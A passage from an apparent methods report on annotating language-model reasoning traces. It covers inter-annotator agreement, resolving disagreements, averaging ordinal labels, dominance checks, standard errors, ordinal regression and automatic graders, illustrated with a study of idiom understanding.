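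Alpha also works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. If the understanding scale includes the unranked labels "not shown" and "cannot tell", researchers can treat them as missing in the ordinal calculation. But when one annotator labels a trace "accurate" and another labels it "not shown", the calculation then leaves out their disagreement. Researchers therefore need a second coefficient to measure agreement on whether a trace can be ranked.

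When most traces get the same label, raw agreement can be very high while the coefficient is mediocre. In the multi-hop study by Chu and colleagues, annotators agreed 97.1% of the time on whether a trace pursued the question, but alpha was only 0.739. About 94% of the labels were "aligned", so two people labelling at random in those proportions would have agreed about 89% of the time. The coefficient mostly reflects the rare failures. When one annotator called a trace misaligned, the other agreed about three-quarters of the time. That figure is more useful than the 97.1% to anyone using the labels to find misaligned traces.

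There is no settled threshold for a good agreement coefficient, and the level needed depends on what the labels are for. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". They report that researchers in computational linguistics usually aim for 0.8 and draw tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.8, while many medical researchers accept much lower values.

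### Disagreement about the kind of reasoning

Two studies from 2026 examined where their annotators disagreed, as well as reporting an agreement coefficient. In both, the annotators labelled the kind of reasoning in a trace, not its quality.

*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested models on inferences where formal logic and ordinary judgement differ. For example, in the standard logic of obligation, "you ought to recycle this bottle" implies "you ought to recycle it or burn it at home", which few people would accept. The team took 34 traces from each of two Qwen3 models, a reasoning model (one trained to reason at length before answering) and a non-reasoning model prompted to work step by step. Two annotators independently classified each trace as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined.

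Agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.29 for the reasoning model and 0.15 for the other model. Most disagreements were between "formal" and "mixed". The annotators had also answered three yes-or-no questions about whether each trace explicitly used logical language, everyday interpretation or expressions of uncertainty. Ozeki and colleagues used these answers to rebuild the main label by rule, without anyone rereading the traces. A trace with only logical cues was labelled "formal", one with only everyday cues "everyday", one with both "conflict", and any other trace "undetermined".

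| Traces from | Kappa, original label | Kappa, rebuilt label |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Non-reasoning model | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The team concludes that the annotators saw the same signals in the reasoning model's traces but combined them differently into a single label. On this view, the non-reasoning model's traces are themselves ambiguous, so a rule for combining signals can't help much there.

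One of the non-reasoning model's traces, about the bottle, shows how combining can go wrong. It includes both the health risks of burning plastic and the logical rule that "P" implies "P or Q". One annotator labelled it "everyday" and the other "mixed", but both could have noticed the rule and disagreed only about whether it mattered enough to change the label.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With 34 traces, kappa can easily be off by 0.2 or 0.3 in either direction. The rebuilt scheme also has different categories, since "undetermined" now includes every trace without a logical or everyday cue, and this alone can change kappa. And 0.48 is still low. The fixed rule gives annotators the same label whenever they see the same signals, so they must have disagreed about the signals in a fair number of the reasoning model's traces too.

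The method is still worth copying for reasoning validity. Annotators could answer a few narrow questions, such as whether the trace cites a clue from the sentence and whether that clue supports the verdict, instead of judging whether the reasoning in the whole trace is "good". A written rule could then turn their answers into a level. If annotators still disagreed, comparing their answers would show which questions they had answered differently.

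*ReasoningFlow* reports much higher agreement on a more complicated task. Four authors labelled 31 traces from an early reasoning model, with two people labelling each trace. They assigned each step one of eight functions, such as planning, reasoning or reflection, and then marked which earlier steps it was linked to and how. Alpha was 0.885 for the functions and 0.919 for the links.

Annotators most often confused reasoning with some other function, often planning. In one example, the model wrote that Z is a midpoint, so the midpoint formula will give the coordinates of X. One annotator called this reasoning because it draws a conclusion from a fact, and the other called it planning because it states the next calculation; both descriptions fit. Disagreement about a step often led to disagreement about the link from it, since a link's label depends on the step it starts from. A link from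 a reasoning step is an inference, while a link from a planning step is the execution of a plan.

Scores for understanding and for valid reasoning could be connected in the same way. If two annotators disagree about whether a trace takes "off the hook" to mean "freed from blame" or "furious", they may also disagree about whether its argument follows from the definition. The reasoning scores would then look unreliable even though each annotator judged the inference sensibly from their own reading. Settling the definition before grading the reasoning would show how much of the disagreement is about reasoning.

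High agreement among the people who designed a scheme doesn't guarantee that others can apply it as consistently. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), which presents a system for evaluating AI agents on tasks with checkable answers, three annotators sorted 60 steps into six functions, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.47. The texts and categories differed from those in *ReasoningFlow*, so the lower agreement may have little to do with who did the labelling. Having outsiders label the *ReasoningFlow* traces with the same guidelines would give a much better comparison.

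### Low agreement with stable averages

Labels that are unreliable for a single text can still be good enough to compare systems. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, had crowdworkers judge summaries of 100 news articles. Each article had five summaries, four from automatic systems and one reference. Workers judged coherence and repetition separately, either rating summaries from 1 to 7 or ranking the five against each other. Sixty people took part in each task, and three judged each summary.

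To test how stable the averages were, the researchers repeatedly split the judgements into two groups with no annotators or articles in common. They then calculated the correlation between the five systems' average scores in the two groups.

| Task | Alpha for single summaries | Correlation between system averages |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, rated | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Coherence, ranked | 0.43 | 0.98 |
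| Repetition, rated | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Repetition, ranked | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Random errors largely cancel out in an average. Each system received 300 ratings for coherence. If a single rating is typically off by 1.5 points and the errors are independent, the average is typically off by about 0.09. The best system led the second-best by 0.44 points, so errors of that size would rarely change their order.

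The study compared only five systems, and some were far apart, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The correlation also doesn't mean that every difference between systems is real. On repetition, the ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the reference summaries and those of the best automatic system.

If each annotator judges every system equally often, differences in general strictness mostly cancel out, but an annotator's preference for one system's style remains even after averaging over many texts. Steen and Markert simulated studies in which all the systems were equally good but annotators had preferences of the size found in real data. When just three people judged all the summaries, common statistical tests found a difference between systems in about 40% of trials, rather than the intended 5%. They recommend statistical models that account for each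 annotator's tendencies.

Phelps and colleagues' idiom study also had three people grade everything. The gap it found between the 1.5B model and the larger ones is probably too big for personal preference to explain, but small differences among the three larger models are much less reliable. If one annotator liked the 70B model's style, grading more traces would not remove that bias.

Steen and Markert also found that, for a fixed number of judgements, judging each summary once is better for comparing systems than judging fewer summaries several times. The idiom team collected 900 readings, three for each of 300 traces. Reading 900 different traces once would have given better averages for the models, ideally with more annotators. But agreement can't be measured without some overlap, and rare labels need a lot of it. Artstein and Poesio cite Krippendorff's recommendation that each label should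 be common enough in the overlapping sample to produce at least five agreements by chance. That means 125 traces with two readings each for a label that annotators use on 20% of traces, and 500 for one they use on 10%.

Low agreement is a much bigger problem when the label for a single trace matters, for example when a developer wants to know whether a bad definition caused a particular failure. Averaging over hundreds of other traces doesn't help with that. More annotators would help, but perhaps not enough. If one annotator's scores have a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* annotators has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If *r* is roughly the alpha of 0.22, averaging three annotators gives a reliability of 0.46, and reaching 0.8 takes about 14 annotators, which would cost more than rewriting the guidelines.

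### Separate coefficients for each facet

Krippendorff notes that alpha assesses one variable at a time. Pooling the understanding and reasoning labels into one calculation can make annotators appear to agree when they don't. Suppose two annotators each label understanding "good" in 90% of traces and reasoning "good" in 10%, but choose those traces at random. They agree on 82% of the labels for each facet, the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0. In the pooled data, half the labels are "good", so chance agreement is only 50% and kappa is (0.82 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.64, even though the annotators agree only that understanding is good more often than reasoning.

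Real studies also find large differences in agreement between facets. Chu and colleagues report an alpha of 0.990 for whether the final answer was correct, but 0.726 for whether a step was sound. In *GRACE*, kappa was 0.82 for whether a step was faithful to the supplied text and 0.75 for the type of error. Those kappas are good given that the team deliberately built the test set from traces on which automatic judges disagreed.

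*BrainTRACE* (2026), which tests reasoning about brain scans, reports agreement separately for each stage of the task. Two reviewers scored a model's work on a scale from 1 to 5. Weighted kappa was between 0.65 and 0.94 for the first five stages, but only 0.31 for the last, in which the model combines its findings. The sample had 60 items across all the stages, so each figure is rough. Still, a single coefficient would have hidden the low agreement on the last stage, which is probably the one most like the reasoning facet in the idiom study.

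Annotators don't always agree more on facets that seem objective. In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024), eight annotators judged reasoning steps for relevance, mathematical accuracy, logical consistency and overall correctness. Agreement varied widely between pairs of annotators on all four, including mathematical accuracy, which the instructions limited to arithmetic. The researchers suspect that people have different reasoning styles, which seems an odd explanation for disagreement about arithmetic. Two of the three datasets were about common sense and coin flips, where few steps contain a calculation, so the annotators may have differed in how they judged steps with no arithmetic to check.

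### What to do with the disagreements

Annotators can settle disagreements about a trace by discussing it. In *GRACE*, when two annotators disagreed, another annotator talked to both and then decided. Discussion helps catch slips, such as a definition that one person missed in the middle of a long trace, and it often exposes a gap in the guidelines. However, the more senior or stubborn person may win, and the agreed label looks as certain as one that nobody disputed. Chu and colleagues reduced the risk of one person dominating by giving disputed responses to a separate adjudicator, who went through the same four passes and saw the answers at the same points as the original annotators.

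Annotators can't measure agreement from labels they settled in discussion, because those labels are no longer independent. The *ReasoningFlow* annotators first worked alone and calculated alpha from those labels. They then discussed their differences and revised the guidelines, so their coefficients describe the guidelines before the revision.

Taking the majority or the mean is quicker and involves no social pressure. But there may be no majority, especially with five labels and three annotators. Zheng and colleagues dropped the roughly 30% of their solutions that had none, which removes the hardest cases. A majority label also looks more certain than the individual votes justify. In *AlphaDiana*, a language model's labels matched those of individual annotators 76% of the time on average, but matched the majority 91% of the time.

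The mean can always be calculated, but it hides disagreement, as it did in the idiom study. Scoring the labels in the worked example as 0, 1 and 2 gives a mean of 0.9 in both cases, so a report with only the mean would not distinguish mild from severe disagreement.

The third option is to keep every label and report the spread. In a chapter on agreement, Artstein argues for using agreement studies to explore patterns in the data, not merely to accept or reject an annotation scheme. Overall coefficients can hide the effects of difficult items, complicated labels and differences between annotators. If disagreements between "none" and "accurate" cluster in traces that use an idiom correctly without defining it, the guidelines need a rule for implied meanings. If they cluster in one annotator's work, that person needs more training. If they remain after both fixes, the traces are probably ambiguous,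 and a single label would be misleading.

Keeping the spread of labels requires several readings of each trace, and three labels give only a rough idea of how divided a larger group would be. A sensible compromise is to publish the original labels for both understanding and reasoning, correct obvious slips through discussion, and mark the traces on which people still disagree. Readers who only want to rank models can use the mean, and those interested in particular failures can exclude the disputed traces or study them.

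### Agreement on a mistake

Consistent labels may still be wrong. Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses can share a prejudice and give the same false account, and they are particularly wary of studies in which long-term collaborators do the labelling. These collaborators may agree because they know the purpose of the research rather than because the written instructions are clear, in which case nobody else can reproduce the labels from the instructions.

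The idiom study could have this problem because three of its authors did the grading. If all three took a missing definition as a sign that the model didn't know the idiom, they would agree perfectly on a score of 0 and could all be wrong.

Annotators who gave high reasoning scores to every trace with a right answer would probably agree more than annotators who carefully checked the inferences, because people agree much more readily about whether an answer is right than about whether a step is sound (coefficients of 0.990 and 0.726 in Chu and colleagues). A very high coefficient for reasoning validity is therefore a reason to check how closely the scores follow answer correctness.

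Krippendorff's requirements, as Artstein and Poesio summarise them, offer some protection. Three or more annotators, chosen by stated criteria, should work independently from written instructions fixed in advance. It also helps if the annotators don't all start from the same position. Artstein and Poesio give the example of an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst, who will seldom agree, but whose advice deserves more trust when they do than advice shared by two optimists. For idiom traces, a team could pair one of its authors with a lexicographer who doesn't know the hypothesis about model size. Their agreement coefficient might well be lower than the one between authors, but it would be better evidence that the labels describe the traces.

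## Statistical theory of turning ordinal labels into average scores

Computing a model's average score requires assigning a number to each label. The choice of numbers sets the distances between labels, and it can change which model has the higher average, even when annotators agree on every label.

### A ranking that depends on the scores

Suppose annotators use the idiom study's five labels for understanding to grade ten traces from each of two models. The counts are invented.

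| Label | Model A | Model B | Idiom study's score | Score from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No definition | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Focus on single word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Inaccurate definition | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Partial definition | 0 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Accurate definition | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| **Average for A / B** | | | **1.5 / 1.2** | **3.0 / 3.6** |

The same labels give model A a higher average than model B with the scores that Phelps and colleagues used, but a lower average with scores from 1 to 5.

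Some of the reversal comes from the bottom of the scale, because scoring from 1 to 5 gives a false definition a higher score than a missing one. But the order can flip even if the three lowest labels stay at 0 and only the score for a partial definition changes. Let that score be *x*, between 0 and 3. Model A still averages 1.5 and model B averages 0.6*x*, so model B is ahead once *x* exceeds 2.5, which is five-sixths of the score for an accurate definition.

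Phelps and colleagues set the value at two-thirds to emphasise the gap between inaccurate and accurate responses. That is reasonable, but a team that mainly cared whether the model knew enough to tell literal from idiomatic usage might also reasonably set it at nine-tenths and report the opposite ranking. Grading ten thousand traces instead of ten would not resolve the disagreement if the proportion of traces with each label stayed the same.

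### The dispute over averaging

Researchers have argued for decades about averaging ordinal labels, mostly over Likert items, in which people rate a statement on an ordered scale such as 1 to 5. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, looked at articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert items. Every one of those articles that analysed ordinal data treated the labels as evenly spaced numbers. *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching notes, gives the count as 68.

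Liddell and Kruschke show that averaging ordinal ratings can produce false alarms, missed differences and even inversions, in which the group with the higher true average gets the lower average rating. In one of their examples, a t-test on the star ratings of two films strongly favours one film, while an ordinal model strongly favours the other.

An inversion can happen when one group varies more than the other. Suppose the quality of a definition is a point on a continuous line, and annotators give a 1 below 1.5, a 2 from 1.5 to 2.5, and so on, with a 5 for anything above 4.5. A steady model's definitions have a mean quality of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An erratic model's have a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 2. If quality is normally distributed, the steady model's labels average 4.48 and the erratic model's average 4.23. The erratic model's average label is lower because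 its best definitions can't score above 5, while its worst still get low scores.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the facet. Once a definition is accurate, polishing it further may add no value, so the average label is arguably more useful than the average position on the line. The objection is stronger for reasoning, where "good" covers everything from mostly correct connections to a flawless argument.

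*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) treats a rating of generated text as an estimate of how much value the annotator gets from the text. Averaging ratings then assumes that the annotator sees every step on the scale as equally large, which nobody can verify.

They also prove that rounding can reverse a preference even when the steps are equal. Suppose an annotator privately values texts from 0 to 5 and rounds up to a whole number. If system X always produces texts worth 3.0, its average rating is 3. If half of system Y's texts are worth 2.1 and half 3.1, they are rated 3 and 4, so Y's average rating is 3.5, although its texts are worth only 2.6 on average. This reversal can happen only when the true difference is smaller than one step, but a new system is often only slightly better than the old one.

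Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested this on stories written by people and by several sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Earlier work led them to expect five preferences, four of them between neighbouring model sizes or involving the smallest model. Average ratings on a 5-point scale recovered two of the five. Asking annotators how likely they were to prefer one system over another recovered all five. The difference can't be attributed to averaging alone, because the question given to annotators also changed.

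The main defence of averaging ordinal scores is that it works well in practice. Carifio and Perla, in *Resolving the 50-year debate around using and misusing Likert scales*, cite simulations in which the F-test, a standard test for differences between averages, gave accurate results unless the data severely violated its assumptions. They also argue that a sum of several items behaves like a measurement with equal intervals even if the individual items don't. As a rule of thumb, they recommend using at least eight related items, and they think researchers should only very rarely analyse a single item.

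This defence doesn't seem to cover the idiom study, which has one item for understanding and one for reasoning. One could treat the model as the respondent and each sentence as an item, which would make 15 traces a 15-item scale. That describes the design fairly, but models A and B have ten such items each and their order still depends on the scoring. Liddell and Kruschke also found that averaging several ordinal measurements didn't solve the problem.

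Norman (2010), in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics*, gives a broader defence. Tests on averages need the averages to be roughly normally distributed, and Norman says this holds with as few as five or ten observations per group, however the individual scores are distributed. In a 1960 study that Norman cites, 17 of 20 tests with a nominal error rate of 5% had real rates between 4% and 7%. Norman also found that ordinary and rank-based correlations were almost identical, even on badly skewed data.

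Tests on averages and tests on ranks often lead to the same conclusion on real survey data. In *A Comparison of Parametric and Non-Parametric Methods Applied to a Likert Scale*, they did so in practically every case. The suggested explanation is that the groups were large and their distributions similar. Hand-graded traces may meet neither condition. *Robustness of statistical methods* reports that the early simulations seem to have underestimated how far real data depart from the assumptions. It also deals specifically with scores that pile up at one end of a scale, as the larger models' understanding scores probably do in the idiom study.

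Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the question of how often a test gives false positives from the question of which model is better. Norman's evidence is mostly about false positives. If two models produce the same distribution of labels, they have the same average under any scoring, so the choice of scores does little harm. But Models A and B have different distributions, and even a t-test with a perfect error rate can't show which model is better, because it takes the scores as given.

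Norman's paper borrows an earlier author's argument that a researcher can always draw conclusions about the numbers themselves, regardless of where they came from. Norman admits that this leaves someone else to decide whether the numbers reflect the underlying quality.

An average of ordinal labels has a clear meaning if the scores express how much each label is worth for a stated purpose. For example, it is valid to report that model A scores higher if a partial definition is worth two-thirds of an accurate one, but the claim that model A understands idioms better needs more support.

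### When rescoring cannot change the order

All scorings that give higher labels higher scores rank two models the same way if and only if one model's labels stochastically dominate the other's. This means that, at every level of the scale, the dominant model has at least as large a share of its traces at that level or higher.

The reason is simple. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the scores from the lowest label up, a model's average is the lowest score plus, for each step up the scale, the size of the step times the share of traces that reach it:

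average = *s*₁ + Σ (*s*ₖ − *s*ₖ₋₁) × P(label ≥ *k*)

The difference between two models is therefore:

difference = Σ (*s*ₖ − *s*ₖ₋₁) × [P₁(label ≥ *k*) − P₂(label ≥ *k*)]

A scoring that preserves the order of the labels has no negative steps between levels. Under such a scoring, the second model can't have the higher average if the first model's share of traces at or above each level is at least as large as the second's. If the first model's share is larger at some levels and smaller at others, either model can have the higher average. Making the steps large enough at the levels where a model has the larger share will put that model ahead.

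The table adds a model C, with five accurate definitions, three partial and two inaccurate.

| Share of traces at this level or higher | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on single word | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Inaccurate definition | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Partial definition | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Accurate definition | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Model C dominates A and B, so no order-preserving scoring can rank it below either of them. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A has more definitions labelled accurate and B has more labelled at least partial.

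Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, argue that researchers should check for dominance before comparing any summary number. In their invented example, 100 Marines and 100 college students report how often they feel sad on a scale from 1 to 5. The students average 3.62 and the Marines 2.75, yet 30% of the Marines report always feeling sad, compared with 20% of the students. A rank-based test would also indicate that the students are sadder, so replacing averages with ranks doesn't solve the problem.

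In a small sample, one model may dominate another by chance. Schnuerch and colleagues therefore provide a statistical comparison of four possibilities: identical distributions, a constant shift, dominance without a constant shift, and no consistent order. Dominance also doesn't rule out the inversion Liddell and Kruschke describe, in which the scale has no label for the quality of the best responses.

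The order of the labels also needs to be right. If we treat "no definition" as unranked and leave out model A's five traces with that label, its other five are all accurate and A dominates B. That decision makes a disputed ranking clear, but A's result now rests on half of its traces.

### Averages over annotators

The scores assigned to the labels also matter when averaging over annotators. Three "partial" labels (2, 2 and 2) have the same mean as one "inaccurate" and two "accurate" labels (0, 3 and 3).

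Even this tie depends on the scoring. With scores from 1 to 5, the means are 4 and 4.33. The median label is "partial" in one case and "accurate" in the other, so it separates them, but it doesn't show that one annotator thought the definition was false.

Averaging also assumes that annotators use the scale in the same way. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of one person who scores between 0 and 10 on a 100-point scale and another who scores between 90 and 100. They recommend showing everyone the same best and worst possible responses, so that the ends of the scale mean the same thing to each person. This is impractical for stories, which can be excellent in too many ways, but easy for idioms. A dictionary entry can mark the top of the understanding scale and a plainly false definition the bottom. The ends of the reasoning scale are harder to define, because a trace can reach the right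 reading by several good arguments.

### Reweighting right and wrong answers

The idiom study sampled equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model's overall score needs to be reweighted to match its actual shares of each. The separate averages for right and wrong answers can be used as they are.

Suppose a model is right 85% of the time, and its reasoning averages 2.8 when it is right and 2.0 when it is wrong. The plain average of the two is 2.4. The average over the answers it normally gives is:

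0.85 × 2.8 + 0.15 × 2.0 = 2.68

The adjustment can change a ranking, as two more invented models show.

| | Accuracy | Average when right | Average when wrong | Unweighted | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 95% | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.95 | 2.63 |
| Model E | 60% | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.20 | 2.28 |

Model D reasons badly on the few sentences it gets wrong, and the unweighted average counts those sentences as half of its work.

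The same weights apply to percentages. If 90% of the traces with right answers and 60% of those with wrong answers define the idiom accurately, the overall figure for a model with 85% accuracy is 85.5%, not 75%.

The weight must be the model's accuracy on the dataset the traces came from, not its macro F1. Macro F1 weights the classes equally, so it can differ noticeably from accuracy on MAGPIE, where about 70% of the items are idiomatic. The accuracy should also be measured against the original gold labels, even if some are faulty, because the team used those labels to sort the traces into right and wrong, and the sample changed the proportions of these two groups.

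### Standard errors

An average from a few traces is uncertain because a different set of traces would have given a different result. The standard error estimates how much the average typically varies between such sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the usual formula as the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent observations.

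With 15 traces and a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error is 1.2 / √15 = 0.31. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a model that averages 2.0 could plausibly have a true average from 1.4 to 2.6. Two models scored this way would need averages almost 0.9 apart, on a scale that only goes up to 3, for the difference to be clearly more than chance.

Three annotators produce 45 labels for those 15 traces, but dividing by √45 instead gives 0.18, which is too small. Three people reading the same bad definition will mostly agree that it is bad, so the second and third labels add little information about how often the model writes bad definitions.

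The size of the mistake depends on how closely the labels for one trace resemble each other. If individual labels have a standard deviation of 1.2 and two labels on the same trace correlate at *r*, the standard error is:

0.18 × √(1 + 2*r*)

The standard error is 0.18 if the labels on a trace are unrelated, 0.27 if *r* is 0.6, and 0.31 if the annotators always agree. The easiest solution is to average the three scores for each trace and calculate the standard error from the 15 averages. The naive standard error, which treats all labels as unrelated, is less accurate when the groups of related observations are larger. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing model evaluations, cites work in which the correct standard error was more than three times the naive one.

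Even a correct standard error for traces doesn't account for differences in strictness between annotators. If strictness varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the average score from three annotators is typically off by about 0.17 points. This matters mainly when comparing averages from studies with different annotators.

The usual interval also fails when the results are extreme. If all 15 traces contain an accurate definition, the standard deviation and standard error are both 0, so the interval has zero width, even though 15 traces can't establish that the model never gets a definition wrong. For yes-or-no outcomes, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval for 15 out of 15 runs from 80% to 100%.

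Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Norman more about how much error is acceptable in small samples than about how much there is. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and they consider this a serious failure. That is an error rate of 7.5%, hardly more than the 7% at the top of the range that Norman finds reassuring. For 15 traces near the top of the scale, the stricter view is safer.

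### Ordinal regression

Ordinal regression avoids assigning scores to labels. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, recommend it for research on human-computer interaction, where they found little consensus about methods. They examined 94 papers from one major conference in 2024 and found that 319 of the 527 tests they could classify assumed equal distances between levels. These included 154 uses of methods that researchers often choose in order to avoid such assumptions. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, subtracts one score from another before ranking the differences.

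The version they recommend is the cumulative link model. It assumes that each trace has some underlying quality on a continuous line, and that cutpoints divide the line into the labels. For graded traces, it could take this form:

logit P(label ≤ *k*) = *τ*ₖ − (*m* + *s* + *a*)

The logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). The cutpoint above label *k* is *τ*ₖ, *m* is the effect of the model that wrote the trace, *s* is the effect of the item (here a sentence, which may be easy or hard), and *a* is the effect of the annotator, who may be lenient or strict. The software estimates the cutpoints and effects together.

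Suppose the scale has three labels, with cutpoints at −1 and 0.5. A weaker model has an effect of 0, a stronger one has an effect of 1, and a strict annotator has an effect of −0.5. For an average sentence, the probabilities are:

| | Inaccurate | Partial | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, average annotator | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| Stronger model, average annotator | 12% | 26% | 62% |
| Stronger model, strict annotator | 18% | 32% | 50% |

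With the average annotator, the odds of an accurate definition are 0.61 for the weaker model and 1.65 for the stronger one, which is 2.7 times as high. Under the proportional odds assumption, this ratio is the same at every cutoff on the scale, so the stronger model's odds of a definition that is at least partial are also 2.7 times as high.

The statistical model usually treats sentences and annotators as random effects, meaning as samples from a larger population. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why annotators differ, describes an annotator's effect as that person's baseline. If several models' traces come from the same sentence, each trace also needs its own effect, because its three labels share the trace as well as the sentence.

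Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, apply the same family of models to graded responses from language models. They use simulated data to show how one analysis can estimate both which model is better and which grader is stricter. Adding an effect for each combination of grader and item shows whether the graders differ on particular items. They also suggest using the cutpoints to check whether the levels of a scale are evenly spaced. However, the estimated spacing depends on the distribution the analyst assumes for the underlying quality.

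Ordinal regression may also detect smaller differences. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, simulated ratings of generated text and found that an ordinal analysis of 50 items was about as sensitive as a conventional analysis of 100. They generated the data from an ordinal model, which gave the ordinal analysis an advantage. Their simulations also suggest that even an ordinal analysis needs about 100 items with three ratings each to detect a typical difference between systems, unless the ratings vary unusually little. The idiom study had 60 traces per model across two datasets.

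Results from real data are less dramatic. Syiem and Velloso reanalysed a study of learning in virtual reality that had found no differences in workload between four conditions. Using ordinal models, they found two, in physical demand (p = 0.019) and stress (p = 0.037). But there were 27 comparisons, three on each of nine workload scales, and one or two of these will usually have p < 0.05 by chance, so this isn't good evidence that the original analysis missed something.

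The proportional odds assumption creates a bigger problem for the example at the start of this section. Model A is ahead of model B on accurate definitions but behind on definitions that are at least partial, and a single number can't represent both. A cumulative logit model fitted to those 20 labels estimates a difference of exactly zero, whereas the idiom study's scores favour A and scores from 1 to 5 favour B. The zero is right in that neither A nor B is better throughout, but "no difference" describes them poorly because they have no labels in common.

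Analysts can relax the assumption by letting the effect differ between cutpoints, or by letting one model vary more than another. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial on fitting these more flexible models in R with Bayesian methods. Such models need more data, and three annotators are too few to estimate reliably how much strictness varies among annotators in general. In a study that small, it makes more sense to estimate each annotator's strictness separately and limit the conclusions to those three people.

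### What to report

A team can publish an average alongside less fragile results. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does this when it compares a language model's labels for concepts inside another model with labels written by people. Raters scored how well each label fitted from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Labels by language model | Labels by people |
|---|---|---|
| Average fit | 3.98 | 3.50 |
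| Rated 4 or 5 | 79% | 63% |

A cumulative model that allowed for differences between raters and concepts gave an odds ratio of 2.38 in favour of the language model, with a 95% interval from 1.23 to 4.01. All three results favour the language model, but given that interval, the advantage could be small.

A team that doesn't fit an ordinal model should at least publish how often each label occurred, separately for each model and for right and wrong answers. Readers can then check for dominance or apply their own scores. Reporting only one threshold, such as the share of accurate definitions, is easy to understand but discards information, and Norman warns that splitting scores into two groups can greatly reduce the chance of detecting a real difference. Reporting the share at or above every level avoids this.

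The team should also recalculate its main comparisons under a few other scorings. For understanding, it could keep the lower labels at 0 and an accurate definition at 3, try a partial definition at 1, 2 and 2.5, and then repeat the calculation without the traces that give no definition. If the same model leads every time, the choice of 0, 2 and 3 hardly matters. If the lead changes, the report should state the value at which it does, such as 2.5 for models A and B.

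Readers can't rescore the idiom study's labels from its published averages. The gap between the 1.5B model and the larger ones would probably remain under any sensible scoring, but a different score for partial definitions or OK reasoning could easily change the order of the three larger models.

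## Comparisons of human labels with automatic grading

The idiom study's averages for right and wrong answers are each based on 15 traces per model and dataset, too few to distinguish between the three larger models. An automatic grader could score thousands of traces, but people would still have to score some of the same traces to measure how far its scores differ from theirs.

### How an automatic grader scores a trace

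Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested ten language models on simulated chemistry. Each model proposed up to five experiments to work out which of 20 mechanisms was driving a reaction. Two graders, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, then scored 1,200 of the reasoning traces from 0 to 2 on four facets. For each trace and facet, the grader received a prompt containing:

- the name and definition of the facet
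- an anchor for each score
- the parts of the trace to concentrate on, and things not to reward
- the trace itself, the candidate mechanisms and the latest experimental feedback

The grader returned a score, a confidence from 0 to 1, short pieces of evidence from the trace, and a rationale of one to three sentences. Grading one facet per request takes 9,600 requests in all, but it keeps the facets separate.

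On the predictive reasoning facet, a trace gets 0 if it makes no concrete prediction about the proposed experiment, 1 if its prediction is vague, such as that the rate should increase, and 2 if it predicts different observable outcomes for specific mechanisms. In one pair of examples, both traces correctly identified the plausible mechanisms. One proposed starving the reaction of its starting material, which should stall one mechanism but not two others, and got full marks. The other proposed adding some of the product, which had little to do with the difference it had just described, and got 1 each for its prediction and its experiment. Adapting this prompt to idioms would mean adding a dictionary entry and an instruction not to reward a correct final answer.

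In *MIRAMIND* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the grader splits a trace into units and labels how each unit relates to the question and to earlier units, so irrelevant or contradictory units can be counted. However, the main analysis gives a trace with a wrong final answer a score of zero, so the results partly measure accuracy.

A process reward model scores each step of a trace without a rubric. It takes the question and the trace up to a given step and outputs a number, often between 0 and 1. A separate rule, such as taking the lowest number, combines the step scores into a score for the trace. The meaning of a step score depends on the training labels. Some teams use steps that people have marked as right or wrong. Others have a model finish the solution many times from each step and use the share of attempts that reach the correct answer as the label.

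The second kind of training label would be a poor basis for grading understanding. If a trace about Grandad's telephone defines "off the hook" as "furious", most continuations will still reach "literal", so the false definition gets a high score. The same definition would get a low score in the sentence about Marcus and the inspector. This fits Lee and Hockenmaier's finding that graders trained to predict the final answer were worse at spotting invalid steps. Changing what a process reward model measures is also harder, because a new criterion requires new training labels, not just a new prompt.

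### Time, cost and bad gold labels

Studies seldom report how long annotation takes, but in *BrainTRACE* two neuroradiologists each spent about an hour grading 60 steps, or about a minute per step. The steps were answers to single questions about a series of brain scans, so a trace of several thousand words would take much longer. Even at a minute per label, the idiom study's 1,800 labels would take 30 hours.

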